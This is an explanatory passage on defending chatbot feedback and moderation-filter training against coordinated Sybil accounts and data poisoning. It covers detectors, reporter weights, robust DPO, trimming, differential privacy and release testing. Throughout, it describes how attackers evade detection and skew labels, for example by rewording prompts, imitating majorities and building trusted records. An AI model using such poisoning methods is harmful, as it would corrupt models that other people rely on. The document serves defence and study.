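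Banning everyone on the list would punish about ten innocent people for every colluder, and some colluders could return with new accounts. Even SynchroTrap's precision could be too low for automatic bans on a large service, because an error rate of 1% among two million accounts would mean 20,000 mistakes. Facebook tested whether a person was using each suspected account, and cancelled only the actions that matched at least one action by every other account in the cluster.

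The same detector would be much more useful for choosing training data. If every account gives the same number of ratings, leaving out flagged accounts would remove 95% of the malicious labels and only 0.5% of the honest ones. Users would see no change, and the developer could restore the labels later. When the evidence is weak, the developer could instead give these labels less weight.

However, a detector with a low overall false-alarm rate can still fail badly on the topic under attack. Suppose 300 colluders and 200 honest users rate replies about the town's water. If the detector's errors are random, it removes about one honest user and leaves 15 colluders. But if it reacts mainly to sudden interest in a rare topic, it might flag 95% of both groups, leaving 10 honest users and 15 colluders. The colluders would still supply 60% of the ratings, and the 190 honest users wrongly removed would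 be only 0.02% of all the service's users. A developer should therefore measure false alarms separately on sensitive topics.

Human review can improve the list if reviewers have useful evidence. Tuenti's staff could each check 250 to 350 reports an hour, so one person could review all 5,500 flags in 16 to 22 hours. Tuenti's staff could compare a user's photos with the stated age and look at the user's friends, but someone reviewing a chatbot's ratings might have only a few private conversations, and an honest mistake can look the same as a lie. Reviewing whole clusters would be better, starting with the claims they promote.

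A second automatic check can also help. If it catches 90% of the remaining colluders and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent users on the list, the list will shrink to about 428 colluders and 50 innocent users, so about nine in ten flagged users will be colluders. These figures assume that the two checks make independent errors. Checks for shared networks and for similar prompts do not, for example, because both would wrongly flag the same school class.

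### Honest crowds

Suppose an update makes the chatbot give a dangerous dose for a common medicine. A nurse notices and posts a warning on a forum, and within an hour 400 people have asked the chatbot the same question and voted its answer down. Many copied the nurse's wording, and some opened accounts just to complain. Their downvotes are correct, even though these people are coordinated in the ordinary sense and show most of the traces in the table at the start of this section.

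Some traces can help separate such a crowd from one person's Sybil accounts. Real users are likely to have different devices and histories. A shared network is weaker evidence that one person runs the accounts. Most IP addresses in Facebook's login data served fewer than 100 users a day, but a few served more than 100,000, so innocent people often share an address with a malicious account. None of these traces would distinguish the nurse's readers from 400 real people who had agreed to attack a correct answer.

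The developer therefore has to check whether the complaint is true. When a burst of ratings begins, the service can hold them back from training and send the disputed claim to a reviewer who can check it against a reliable source. If the complaint is true, the developer can correct the answer immediately and use the reviewer's judgement as the label. If it is false, the ratings stay out of training. If nobody can tell, the developer can count the whole crowd as one source, so that the complaint is still included but the crowd's size doesn't decide the outcome.

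This approach also makes a subtler attack harder. Someone who wanted to suppress the nurse's complaint could repeat it from hundreds of obvious Sybil accounts. SynchroTrap's clustering could then link the honest complaints to the fake accounts, because they concern the same claim in the same hour. A service that automatically discarded the whole cluster would keep the dangerous answer.

### Evasion and the loss of honest feedback

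Recent work in federated learning shows how easily Sybil accounts can defeat a test for similarity. In federated learning, organisations train a shared model on their own data and send only the changes to its weights. Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026), in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, divided real patient records among ten simulated hospitals and added Sybil participants. A defence, FoolsGold, which gives less weight to participants whose updates are too similar, stopped Sybils that sent similar updates but failed when the attacker altered each one's updates slightly.

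Checking identities worked better. The system rejected every Sybil without a credential from a trusted authority, and the model performed as well as it did without an attack, even when 60% of the participants were Sybils. The check didn't stop approved hospitals from submitting updates trained on false labels. The system withstood both attacks when it combined the check with a median of the updates, which limits the influence of extreme values.

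Chatbot users submit text and ratings, so these results don't apply directly. An attacker could still do something similar by having a language model reword every prompt, which makes near-identical wording an especially weak signal. Separate devices and payment cards cost more than rewording. Identity checks are also more practical for hospitals, which already have licences, than for anonymous members of the public.

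Attackers can also imitate the majority. In *Benchmarking Robust Aggregation in Gradient Data Marketplaces*, Song, Galhotra and Mehnaz (2025) simulated a market in which organisations sell model updates and a filter decides which ones to buy. They tested a standard baseline and 11 other ways of combining updates on five datasets. The filters repeatedly accepted malicious sellers who had made their updates look alike and rejected honest sellers whose data was unusual. The problem grew over several rounds because underpaid honest sellers left.

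No such market yet operates on a large scale, and chatbot users usually aren't paid for ratings. But a chatbot developer who treats unusual feedback as suspicious could wrongly suspect specialists or speakers of minority languages. If the model then served them worse, they might stop giving feedback.

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied ERC-8004, a live public system in which people and programs rate AI agents on three blockchains. Little feedback remained after they removed ratings from reviewers whose behaviour suggested coordinated Sybil accounts.

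| Blockchain | Reviewers flagged as Sybils | Rated agents left with no valid feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 73.5% | 15.8% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 59.2% | 77.9% |
| Base | 90.6% | 86.8% |

Ethereum had a larger share of flagged reviewers than BNB Smart Chain, but far fewer of its agents lost all their feedback. The damage therefore depends on both the number of suspicious ratings and how they are distributed. A developer who removes only a small share of all ratings could still lose every rating on an obscure topic.

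These percentages are poor estimates for a chatbot. On ERC-8004, creating or destroying a reputation typically cost less than six cents, and reviewers rarely had to show that they had used the agent. A chatbot company can at least confirm that a conversation took place. The detector may also have flagged some honest reviewers, in which case its errors caused part of the loss of feedback.

When few or no ratings on a topic remain after filtering, the developer shouldn't assume that those left represent users' opinions. It is safer to leave the chatbot's answers on that topic unchanged until trusted reviewers have supplied new labels.

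## User reports and caught attacks as labels for moderation

Chatbot services and social platforms use moderation filters to block abusive or dangerous messages. Many of the labels used to train these filters come from users' reports and appeals against blocks. Developers also train filters on attacks they have caught. A coordinated group can exploit all these sources, although the real campaigns described below targeted email and social networks rather than chatbots.

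### How each signal can mislead a filter

A user's report suggests that the filter should have blocked a message. If the developer labels every reported message as abuse, a group can report harmless messages about a religion or a political opponent, and the next filter trained on these labels may block other people's messages on the same subject.

A "not abusive" mark has the opposite effect. For instance, spammers can mark their own emails "not spam" so that the filter lets similar emails through. Appeals can have the same effect if the service automatically restores messages when no reviewer answers in time. Honest people who don't bother to appeal leave the filter's mistakes uncorrected, while persistent attackers may appeal every block.

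When a developer catches an attack and adds it to the training set as abuse, the label is usually correct. But the attacker chose the words, and a filter trained on them may learn to associate any harmless ones with abuse.

In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in the laboratory that an attacker could make the spam filter SpamBayes useless by controlling only 1% of its training messages. In a more focused attack, they stopped victims from receiving particular emails.

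### Blocking innocent speech or allowing abuse

Suppose a service handles a million messages a day, of which 1% are abusive. Its filter misses 10% of the abusive messages, or 1,000 a day, and wrongly blocks 1% of the others, or 9,900 a day. Doubling the rate of wrongful blocks would add 9,900 errors a day, while doubling the rate of missed abuse would add only 1,000.

One missed message can do far more harm than one wrongful block, though. If a is the harm of blocking an innocent message and b is the harm of allowing an abusive one, the service should block a message when the probability that it is abusive exceeds

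a / (a + b).

The threshold is 50% if the two errors are equally harmful, and 10% if wrongly allowing the message would be nine times as harmful as wrongly blocking it. A service can reasonably set a lower threshold for instructions on making a weapon than for an insult.

Wrongful blocks are harder for outsiders to notice. Emerj's *Crowdsourced Content Moderation* explains that users can flag abuse that reaches them, but reviewers have to look for harmless posts that the filter blocked before publication. Average error rates can also hide this damage. If a poisoned filter blocked all 500 daily messages about one small community, the overall rate of wrongful blocks would rise by only about 0.05 percentage points.

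### False "not spam" votes

In *Spam or ham?*, Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) describe how spammers used bots to control large numbers of compromised webmail accounts. The bots sent spam and voted "not spam" on spam that arrived in those accounts. According to the paper, these votes caused filters to treat spam as legitimate, so the spammers could use the same internet addresses for longer.

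This is evidence that false votes affected real filtering decisions. It doesn't show that the votes changed a trained model, because a filter can also use a running count of votes to decide whether to trust a sender. The accounts had real owners, so a rule that trusted only older accounts might not have excluded them.

Google's Elie Bursztein later reported similar attacks on Gmail. In *Attacks against machine learning* (2018), he wrote that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as "not spam". Google saw at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

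Bursztein describes these as attempts to skew the classifier and doesn't say that any succeeded. Gmail combined several models with a reputation system and other checks, so skewing one model might not have been enough to get spam into inboxes. His account is good evidence that organised groups try to poison filters, but not a basis for estimating how many false reports they would need.

### Company names as slurs

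On 22 September 2016, users of /pol/, the 4chan board that had attacked Tay six months earlier, started "Operation Google". They were reacting to Conversation AI, a tool that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw developed to detect online harassment. They proposed replacing racial slurs with the names of technology companies and products, such as "Google" for black people and "Skype" for Jews.

Sources give two accounts of the aim. Magu, Joshi and Luo (2017), in *Detecting the Hate Code on Social Media*, describe the words as a code to avoid automatic detection. According to the Daily Dot, the organisers wanted Google's tool to recognise the code, at least at first, so that Google would censor its own name. BuzzFeed News' *Racist Social Media Users Have A New Code To Avoid Censorship* mentions both aims. The two aims conflict because a filter that learned the code would catch the people using it to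 avoid detection.

*Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump* (2016), a study of /pol/, found that on the campaign's first day "google" appeared on the board at more than five times its normal rate, and "Skype" at almost twice. The burst had died down by 26 September, though both words remained somewhat more common than before.

The campaign had much less effect on Twitter. On the busiest day, the campaign's most popular hashtag appeared in five of about three million tweets in a 1% sample of public tweets, which suggests roughly 500 tweets across the whole site. The researchers counted only hashtags, so they would have missed tweets that used "google" as a slur without a hashtag.

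There is no evidence that the campaign changed Google's filter. At the time, The Forward's *Online racists come up with new offensive codewords* doubted that the users could defeat it. One obstacle was that people often use the word "Google" innocently. If a training set contains 1,000 abusive messages with the word and 99,000 innocent ones, only 1% of the messages with the word are abusive. But a training set built mainly from reported messages might contain only 100 of those innocent examples, which would raise the figure to 91%. In that case, the campaign could have worked even if reviewers had labelled every message correctly.

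### Mass reporting

In mass reporting, many accounts report the same person or post to get them removed from a platform. This can work without changing any model, for example if the platform automatically hides a post after a certain number of reports. The reports count as data poisoning only if the platform later trains a filter on the removed posts as examples of abuse.

Bursztein calls the wider practice of abusing user feedback "feedback weaponisation". He says people have used it to harm competitors, take revenge and cover their tracks, and he shows a black-market post about how to "use Google" to take out a competitor. In 2017, 4chan users left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to lower its ranking in the Google and Apple app stores. Bursztein doesn't claim that these ratings changed a moderation filter.

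| Campaign | What the group did | Known effect | Did a trained model change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised webmail accounts, reported in 2011 | Voted "not spam" on spam | Filters let spam through, and senders lasted longer | Not established |
| Gmail, 2017–18 | Reported huge amounts of spam as "not spam" | None reported | Not established |
| Operation Google, 2016 | Used company names as slurs | Brief burst on 4chan, little spread on Twitter | No evidence that it did |
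| CNN's app, 2017 | Left thousands of one-star ratings | Bursztein doesn't report how far the ranking fell | No evidence that it did |

### From report to label

A developer can use reports to find possible mistakes without letting users decide the labels:

1. Put reported messages, appeals and "not abusive" marks in a queue for review, with one entry for each message however many people report it.
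2. Put the most urgent cases first, based on the possible harm and on the past accuracy of the people reporting them.
3. Have paid reviewers judge the cases at the top of the queue and a random sample of other messages, including blocked ones.
4. Use the reviewers' verdicts as labels, and use the same verdicts to update each reporter's record.
5. After a burst of reports, delay retraining until reviewers have checked a sample of the messages involved.

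Bursztein likewise advises against letting feedback trigger penalties directly, and against assuming that whoever benefits from fake feedback arranged it. Google saw many cases of attackers giving fake likes to legitimate content, either to hide their own activity or to get innocent people penalised.

Requiring a minimum number of reports is a weak substitute for review. In a discussion among network operators, someone suggested treating a source's email as spam only after two complaints. Ramasubramanian (2009), in *Yahoo and their mail filters*, replied that spammers would get around the rule by "horizontally scaling", or spreading their activity more widely. The rule also wouldn't stop coordinated false reports, because a group could easily supply two complaints.

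The random sample matters because organised groups can choose which messages are reported most. It also shows what share of the filter's blocks are wrong. If 80 of 400 randomly chosen blocked messages are harmless, about 20% of all blocks are wrong, give or take about four percentage points. A random sample is much less useful for finding rare abuse. If one allowed message in 1,000 is abusive, reviewers would have to read about 1,000 to find one, so they still need users' reports.

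Labels from the queue don't represent all messages, so the developer should reweight them before training. Suppose 10,000 messages are waiting, and reviewers judge the 900 most urgent and a random 100 of the remaining 9,100. Each message in the random sample represents 91 messages and should have 91 times the weight of an urgent one. This helps prevent the filter from learning that a subject is abusive just because people often report it. The developer may need to limit these weights so that one reviewing mistake doesn't have too much influence.

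A delay would have been useful during Operation Google, when the main burst lasted only about four days. But a burst can also mean a new kind of abuse is spreading, so reviewers should still remove harmful messages immediately.

### A worked example of reporter weights

The reliability weights for ratings also work for reports if the developer knows how often each person has been right. A simple version gives each reporter the weight

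w = log [(c + 1) / (m + 1)],

where c is the number of their past judgements that reviewers confirmed and m is the number that reviewers rejected. Adding one to each number gives new users a weight of zero and prevents one lucky report from producing an infinite weight.

Suppose 20 new accounts report a post as abusive. Three regular users, each of whom has been right 18 times and wrong twice, mark it as not abusive.

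| Users | Judgement | Record | Weight per user | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 new accounts | Abusive | None | log 1 = 0 | 0 |
| 3 regular users | Not abusive | 18 right, 2 wrong | log (19/3) = 1.85 | 5.5 |

Removal wins 20 to 3 on a simple count, but keeping the post wins on the weighted total. Suppose each of the 20 accounts has made eight correct reports and no false ones. Each then has a weight of log 9, or 2.2, and together they outweigh the regular users by 44 to 5.5. The group would have needed 160 correct reports to build those records, which makes an attack more work but doesn't prevent it. The weights should therefore affect only a message's place in the queue, and a reviewer should decide the label.

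The records must come from independent reviewers. If the platform counted a report as correct whenever the post came down, a successful mass-reporting campaign would improve the record of every account that took part. Reviewers should also check some reports at random. Otherwise, they would mostly judge posts that many people reported and learn little about people who report things nobody else notices.

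As with ratings, a user who has usually been wrong gets a negative weight. An attacker could therefore protect an abusive post by building up a bad record and then reporting the post. Setting a minimum weight of zero removes the incentive.

Bursztein suggests limiting how many examples one user can contribute, or reducing the weight of each further example. If a user's second report counted for half as much as the first, the third for a third as much, and so on, that user's 100 reports would count as much as about five full-weight reports. This would limit the influence of prolific attackers, but also of volunteers who report a lot of real abuse.

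### Finding abuse with one trusted rater

In *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, Ghosh, Kale and McAfee (2011) used mathematical proofs and simulations to show that a platform can sometimes identify abusive posts without knowing most raters' records. The platform does need to know one rater who is right more than half the time.

In their model, each post t has a quality qₜ of 1 if it is acceptable and −1 if it is abusive. Users rate it 1 or −1, and user i is right with probability ψᵢ. To compare two posts, s and t, the algorithm multiplies each user's ratings of the two posts and adds up the results. If everyone rates both posts and makes independent errors, the expected total is

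qₛ × qₜ × Σᵢ (2ψᵢ − 1)².

The squared terms can't be negative, so the expected total is positive if the posts have the same quality and negative if they differ, provided that at least some users do better or worse than chance. Liars don't reverse the result, because someone who always lies still gives the same rating to two acceptable posts and opposite ratings to an acceptable post and an abusive one. Someone who answers at random adds zero to the total on average.

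The algorithm makes this comparison for every pair of posts and divides them into two groups based on the overall pattern. (It uses the signs of the entries in the leading eigenvector of the table of totals.) The pattern alone doesn't show which group is abusive, so the algorithm picks the labeling that matches more of the trusted rater's ratings.

The platform doesn't need to know exactly how accurate the trusted rater is, but a less accurate rater has to judge more posts. A 95% guarantee requires more than about 55 posts if the rater is right 90% of the time, or more than about 220 if they are right 70% of the time. It also requires enough other raters.

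In one simulation, 1,000 users each rated up to 10% of 5,000 posts. The error rate fell to zero when the average value of (2ψᵢ − 1)² reached 0.3, the value when every user is right about 77% of the time. The error rate was also low in a smaller simulation with 100 users and 1,000 posts. Both simulations included inaccurate users but no colluders.

Ghosh and colleagues do prove that the method can tolerate a few colluders. If b colluders join n honest users whose average value of (2ψᵢ − 1)² is k, the bound on the share of misclassified posts rises by

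6b / (k × n).

With 1,000 honest users and k = 0.3, five colluders would add ten percentage points to the worst-case bound. The actual damage could be much smaller, but the guarantee is weak against a large group.

Ghosh and colleagues also considered camouflage aimed at a single post. In their analysis, the chance of error stays small if the colluding group is small compared with the combined competence of the honest users, assuming all those users rate the post. If only three honest people have rated an obscure post, thousands of accurate ratings on other posts won't protect it from 20 trusted colluders.

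The method also needs both positive and negative ratings. Someone who sees a post and doesn't report it hasn't necessarily judged it acceptable, so a platform with only a report button would have to ask some users for explicit ratings. A chatbot developer would first have to get several people to rate the same items, as with the other methods that compare raters.

### Retraining a safety filter on caught attacks

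Automatic retraining lets a safety filter adapt quickly when attackers find a new way around it. After the developer catches an attack, software turns it into training examples for the next version of the filter. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found in laboratory tests that poisoning 1% of the training data could make an automatically retrained filter block harmless messages or let dangerous ones through.

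Developers should therefore treat caught attacks as untrusted user input, even when there is no doubt that they are attacks. Huang and colleagues recommend making security mechanisms like this resistant to attack before deploying them. They also argue that a system can't combine fast adaptation, good performance on new examples and resistance to poisoning. Their experiments show that automatic retraining can create a new weakness while fixing an old one, but they don't prove that no system can combine all three.

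The developer can block the attack within hours using a temporary rule, while reviewers check the examples meant for training the filter. Reviewers should sample everything that will enter the training set, not only the original attack, and look for harmless subjects or words that appear mainly in the abusive examples. Adding ordinary messages that contain the same words helps keep the filter from associating those words with abuse.

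Limiting how many training examples can come from one account or incident would also help. If the possible harm is severe and waiting for these checks seems dangerous, the developer can use a stricter rule for a few days and accept more wrongful blocks. Setting a fixed date for removing the rule keeps those blocks from becoming permanent.

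## Training on the remaining labels and testing the update before release

Some malicious labels will get past every filter, so the developer has to limit their effect during training and check the new model before release. The evidence for the training methods is mathematical or comes from laboratory tests, most of which used random or simulated mistakes instead of colluding users. The fullest public account of release testing that missed a problem concerns the sycophantic GPT-4o update deployed in April 2025.

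### Correcting the loss for random errors

If the developer knows how often users give the wrong label, they can adjust the training loss so that the errors cancel out on average.

Suppose a label has two possible values, and each user reports the wrong one with probability ε, the flip rate. Let ℓ(y) be the ordinary loss for label y and ℓ(not y) the loss for the opposite label. The developer wants a corrected loss L that, averaged over the random flips, equals the ordinary loss for the true label. That has to hold whichever label is true, which gives two equations:

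(1 − ε) L(y) + ε L(not y) = ℓ(y)

(1 − ε) L(not y) + ε L(y) = ℓ(not y)

Multiplying the first by 1 − ε and the second by ε, then subtracting, eliminates L(not y). Since (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε, the result is

L(y) = [(1 − ε) ℓ(y) − ε ℓ(not y)] / (1 − 2ε).

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, applied this correction to DPO, which tunes a model on preferences between pairs of replies. They proved, for a simplified model, that the corrected method needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels as ordinary DPO needs with clean data.

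| Flip rate | Weight on the reported label | Weight on the opposite label | Labels needed, relative to clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.03 | −0.03 | 1.1 times |
| 10% | 1.13 | −0.13 | 1.6 times |
| 40% | 3 | −2 | 25 times |
| 49% | 25.5 | −24.5 | 2,500 times |

In laboratory tests, the correction worked well against the errors it was designed for. Chowdhury and colleagues used 10,000 comparisons to train a small language model, GPT-2 Large, to write positive film reviews. They flipped each label with 40% probability, and a separate program scored the reviews. Ordinary DPO scored 0.99 with clean labels and 0.88 after the flips. Robust DPO scored 0.99 despite the flips. When they trained a reward model first, the correction raised the score from 0.78 to 0.94.

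They also tested the method on Anthropic's public dataset of dialogue comparisons, without adding any errors. GPT-4 compared a 7-billion-parameter model's replies with the dataset's chosen replies. Ordinary DPO raised the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the model's replies by 46%, and robust DPO raised it by 51%.

### Choosing a flip rate

The proof assumes that the developer knows ε, but nobody knew its true value for Anthropic's data. Chowdhury and colleagues tried four values from 10% to 40%, and 10% worked best. Another method, described below, treated only 1.2% of the labels in the same collection as outliers. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people judged comparisons from this collection and disagreed with the existing labels 44% of the time.

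These figures measure slightly different things, since two people can disagree about a pair of replies without either person being mistaken. They still show that a developer can't simply look up the flip rate. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing it by cross-validation, but if the held-back labels come from the same users, they will include the attackers' labels too.

### A 3% correction on a topic with 94% false labels

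In the drinking-water example, the group supplies 3,000 of the service's 103,000 ratings, so a developer might set ε to 3%. But the correction assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong, which is far from true for ratings on the town's water, because the group supplies 94% of them.

Treat each rating as a vote on whether the "unsafe" reply is better than the "safe" one. If a share q of the votes favours "unsafe", the corrected loss leads the model to estimate that the share without errors would have been

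(q − ε) / (1 − 2ε).

With q at 93.75% and ε at 3%, this comes to 96.5%. The correction makes the model more confident in the false claim because the formula treats some of the honest minority's votes as errors.

Chowdhury and colleagues describe the same effect in terms of training steps. Robust DPO takes a larger step toward every label, true or false, than ordinary DPO does. This helps when most labels are right, but when most are false, the model learns the falsehood faster.

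Setting ε to 93.75% for this topic would solve the problem, since the formula would then estimate that nobody honestly prefers "unsafe". But a true claim with 6.25% false votes would produce the same ratings, so the developer again needs outside information, such as a reviewer's judgement about the water. If the rate is exactly 50%, knowing it doesn't help, because the votes are equally likely to favour either answer and the formula divides by zero.

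Once a reviewer has checked the claim, the developer no longer needs the corrected loss for that topic, but it is still useful for the scattered errors that honest users make in the rest of the data.

### Treating some labels as outliers

A developer can also let the training procedure decide which labels to distrust. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, gave each comparison its own offset δ, which can explain away a label that the reward model doesn't fit. If the reward model gives the chosen reply a score r₁ and the rejected reply r₂, the method models the probability of the observed label as

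σ(r₁ − r₂ + δ),

where σ is the function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A penalty of λ|δ| keeps most offsets at zero. The best offset has a simple formula,

δ = max[log(1/λ − 1) − (r₁ − r₂), 0],

so calculating it adds almost nothing to the cost of training.

The offset limits how strongly one label can affect the reward model. Under the ordinary loss, the gradient with respect to the score difference has a magnitude of one minus the probability the model assigns to the label, so it is close to 1 for a very improbable label. With the offset, the magnitude can't exceed λ. If λ is 0.1, even a very improbable label has no more effect than a label with a 90% probability has under the ordinary loss.

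Bukharin and colleagues proved that this method can recover the true rewards as accurately as ordinary training on clean data, up to a constant factor, provided that the number of false labels grows more slowly than the dataset. The false labels can be deliberate and follow any pattern.

They tested the method on three simulated robots that learned to move from computer-generated comparisons. In the hardest test, they flipped the labels on the clearest comparisons, where one movement was much better than the other. The results below are shown as a share of what the robot achieved when trained on the true reward.

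| Simulated robot | Clearest 6% flipped, ordinary loss | Clearest 6% flipped, with offsets | Clearest 25% flipped, ordinary loss | Clearest 25% flipped, with offsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Ant | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Hopper | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

The offsets helped in five of the six cases, but at 25% neither method produced a useful robot. The results also varied a lot between runs.

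On language tasks, Bukharin and colleagues combined the offsets with DPO and had Claude 3 Sonnet judge the results. Replies from their 7-billion-parameter model beat those of the starting model 64% of the time in dialogue, compared with 60% for ordinary DPO. For summaries of Reddit posts, the figures were 62% and 58%. The advantage remained when they flipped some labels at random. They didn't test the method against a group that gave the same false label on one subject.

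On a topic where the group has a majority, capping the force of each label makes the result worse. Suppose λ is 0.1 and the model can change its predictions about the water without affecting other topics. The 200 honest labels push against the false claim with a combined force of at most 20. The group's 3,000 labels balance that when each pushes with a force of only 0.0067, which happens when the model gives the "unsafe" reply a 99.3% probability of being better. Under the ordinary loss, that probability would have stopped at 94%. The method also gives offsets to the honest labels, because the model now assigns them a low probability.

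*Trimming*, which discards the worst-fitting labels, has the same weakness. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) describes a version that looks for the share 1 − ε of the labels that a single reward model can fit best and trains on those. Nika, Mandal and colleagues extended the approach to settings with several decision-makers in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026). Their guarantees hold even if an attacker sees the whole dataset and corrupts any share below one half.

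Trimming can fail even when a group supplies only 3% of a service's ratings. Suppose the developer trims 3,000 labels from the 103,000. Removing the group's labels would leave 100,000 honest ones, including many that fit poorly because honest people disagree. Removing the 200 honest ratings about water and the 2,800 worst-fitting ratings on other subjects would leave a set that fits better, because the group's labels all agree, so trimming would keep the group's false labels.

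The guarantee is consistent with this, because its error bound depends on how well the data cover every kind of case. In one of Nika and colleagues' results, the bound is roughly ε divided by a measure of how well the data cover the least-covered feature. For a subject with very few honest ratings, that measure can be so small that the bound is too large to be useful. The results also apply only to linear models, in which a score is a weighted sum of fixed features.

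### Capping each user's influence

The offset method caps the influence of each label, but a user can supply many labels. To cap each user's total influence, the developer adds up the changes that the user's labels would make to the model's weights. If the combined change is a vector longer than a limit C, the developer scales it down to length C before combining it with the other users' changes.

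Limiting the length of each user's summed changes to C affects honest enthusiasts less than capping their number of ratings. Suppose every label calls for a change of length 1. If a user gives 100 ratings on unrelated subjects, the changes point in different directions and add up to a length of about 10. An attacker's 100 ratings for one false claim all point the same way, so they add up to 100. With C at 10, the honest user's total is almost unchanged and the attacker's is cut by 90%. The limit doesn't stop an attacker who uses 300 accounts with one rating each, because no account reaches it.

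*Differential privacy* adds random noise to the capped changes so that nobody can tell from the trained model whether a particular person's data were in it. Its user-level version also limits how much one user can affect the result. For any possible outcome of training, such as the finished model calling the water unsafe,

P(outcome with the user's labels) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without them).

This ε is a privacy setting and has nothing to do with the flip rate. A smaller ε requires more noise. (Practical versions usually also allow a tiny probability that the bound fails.)

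The bound weakens quickly as the group grows. Each added user multiplies it by e^ε, so k users multiply it by e^(kε). The table uses ε = 0.1 and an outcome that would have a 1% chance without the group.

| Colluders | Largest possible factor | Highest possible chance of the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 10 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 100 | about 22,000 | 100% |
| 300 | about 10 trillion | 100% |

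For a hundred colluders, the bound only limits outcomes that were already less likely than about one in 22,000. The colluders might still fail, but differential privacy no longer rules out their success. Each Sybil account counts separately, so the same bound applies to one person with a hundred accounts.

The noise also limits the influence of honest minorities. If ten users can hardly change the model, neither can ten residents who know that the chatbot has given the wrong emergency number. A developer can correct such errors through trusted reviewers, whose labels don't need the same limit.

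### Rules that don't reward lying

A way of combining ratings is *strategyproof* if nobody can get a result they prefer by misreporting what they think. Averaging is not strategyproof. Suppose four people rate a reply 6, 7, 8 and 9 out of 10, and a fifth thinks it deserves a 5. If the fifth person rates it honestly, the average is 7, but if they give it a 0, the average falls to 6. The median, or middle rating, is 7 in both cases, so the fifth person gains nothing by exaggerating.

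The median is less accurate than the average when everyone is honest. If honest errors follow a bell curve, the median needs about 57% more ratings to reach the same precision.

Giving up reliability weights can reduce accuracy more. If a service gives more weight to users with good records, people have a reason to label ordinary items strategically so that their later labels count for more, which is how camouflage works. Counting all votes equally when there are two possible answers removes that reason. But suppose one user is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time, all independently. Weighted voting follows the first user and is right 90% of the time, while a simple majority is right only 79% of the time.

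With three or more options, any non-random voting rule under which every option can win either lets one voter always decide the outcome or sometimes rewards a dishonest ranking, according to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reviews research which found that training on comparisons can amount to a Borda count, a voting rule in which an option earns a point for every rival that a voter ranks below it. Someone who wants a particular reply to win a Borda count can help it by ranking its strongest rival last, even if they think that rival is second best.

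Some researchers therefore aim for rules that let people gain little by lying. An and Du describe systems, developed mainly for auctions, that train a neural network to keep each participant's *regret* low, meaning the most that person could gain by lying. Measuring regret during training requires a search for the best lie, and a weak search can make the rule look safer than it is.

Strategyproof rules are a poor defence against malice. They remove the incentive to misreport preferences, but the group in the drinking-water example prefers the false answer. If its members outnumber the honest raters, they can state that preference openly and win under the median or a majority vote.

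### Testing the likely target slices

With any of these training methods, the model can still learn false labels on a topic where they are the majority, so the developer has to test that topic separately before release. An average over all traffic won't reveal the problem.

Suppose the update raises the chatbot's error rate from 34% to 73% on a topic that accounts for 0.2% of traffic. *LLM Hypnosis* reports those rates for its experiment with fake financial news and 1% poisoned data. The overall error rate rises by 0.002 × 39, or about 0.08 percentage points. A general test with 10,000 random prompts would include about 20 on this topic and record about eight extra errors. If the chatbot normally makes 1,000 errors on such a test, the total varies by about 30 from one sample to the next, so an increase of eight would not stand out.

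A test with 200 prompts on the topic itself would show about 68 errors before the update and 146 after it. The difference is more than eight times its standard error, so chance is an implausible explanation. The test is less useful for detecting small changes, because a rise in the error rate from 34% to 44% would be only about two standard errors.

The calculation treats the prompts as independent. Two hundred rewordings of one question contain less information than 200 different questions, so the developer should vary the substance as well as the wording. The test should also include open-ended questions, since the false claims in *LLM Hypnosis* affected answers to them much less than answers to multiple-choice questions.

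The developer can't test every subject, but some are more likely targets. These include subjects with few honest raters, subjects where ratings suddenly increased during the training period, and subjects where someone could gain from a false answer, such as a medicine, an election or a company's safety record. The test questions should be a trusted set that is kept secret. The set should also stay the same between updates so that the results are comparable.

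Testing many topics will produce false alarms. If the developer tests 100 topics and investigates any rise of more than two standard errors, about two topics will show a rise that large by chance. Repeating the test on the flagged topics with fresh prompts will eliminate most of the false alarms.

Ordinary accuracy scores can also stay high when many training labels are wrong. When Wu trained reward models on Anthropic's dialogue comparisons, flipping 10% of the labels at random reduced accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Halving the average difference between the models' scores for better and worse replies required flipping 16% of the labels for a small model and 33% for a larger one.

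The damage also depended on which labels were flipped. When Wu flipped the 30% of comparisons that the reward model scored as closest, the model's scores became almost useless, but flipping the 30% it scored as clearest did much less harm. In the robot experiments by Bukharin and colleagues, flipping the clearest comparisons was very damaging, so it isn't certain which labels an attacker should flip. The studies used different tasks, and Bukharin and colleagues identified the clearest comparisons using the true rewards rather than a reward model's scores.

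Wu's next experiment suggests that a reward model is a poor check on the chatbot trained with it. A language model wrote 64 replies to each of 200 prompts, and reward models trained on labels with different amounts of corruption picked the best one. When half the labels were flipped, a reward model trained on the original labels rated the chosen replies no better than random picks. Yet the corrupted model's own scores kept rising as it had more replies to choose from. Meta's use of predicted hearts as a release check could fail in the same way.

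### Training with and without the suspect accounts

If the developer suspects certain accounts but isn't sure, they can train the update twice, once with those accounts' labels and once without, and ask both versions the same questions. Comparing both versions with the previous release helps separate the effect of these labels from that of other changes.

| With the suspect labels | Without them | Likely explanation |
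|---|---|---|
| More errors than the previous release | About the same as the previous release | The suspect labels caused the errors |
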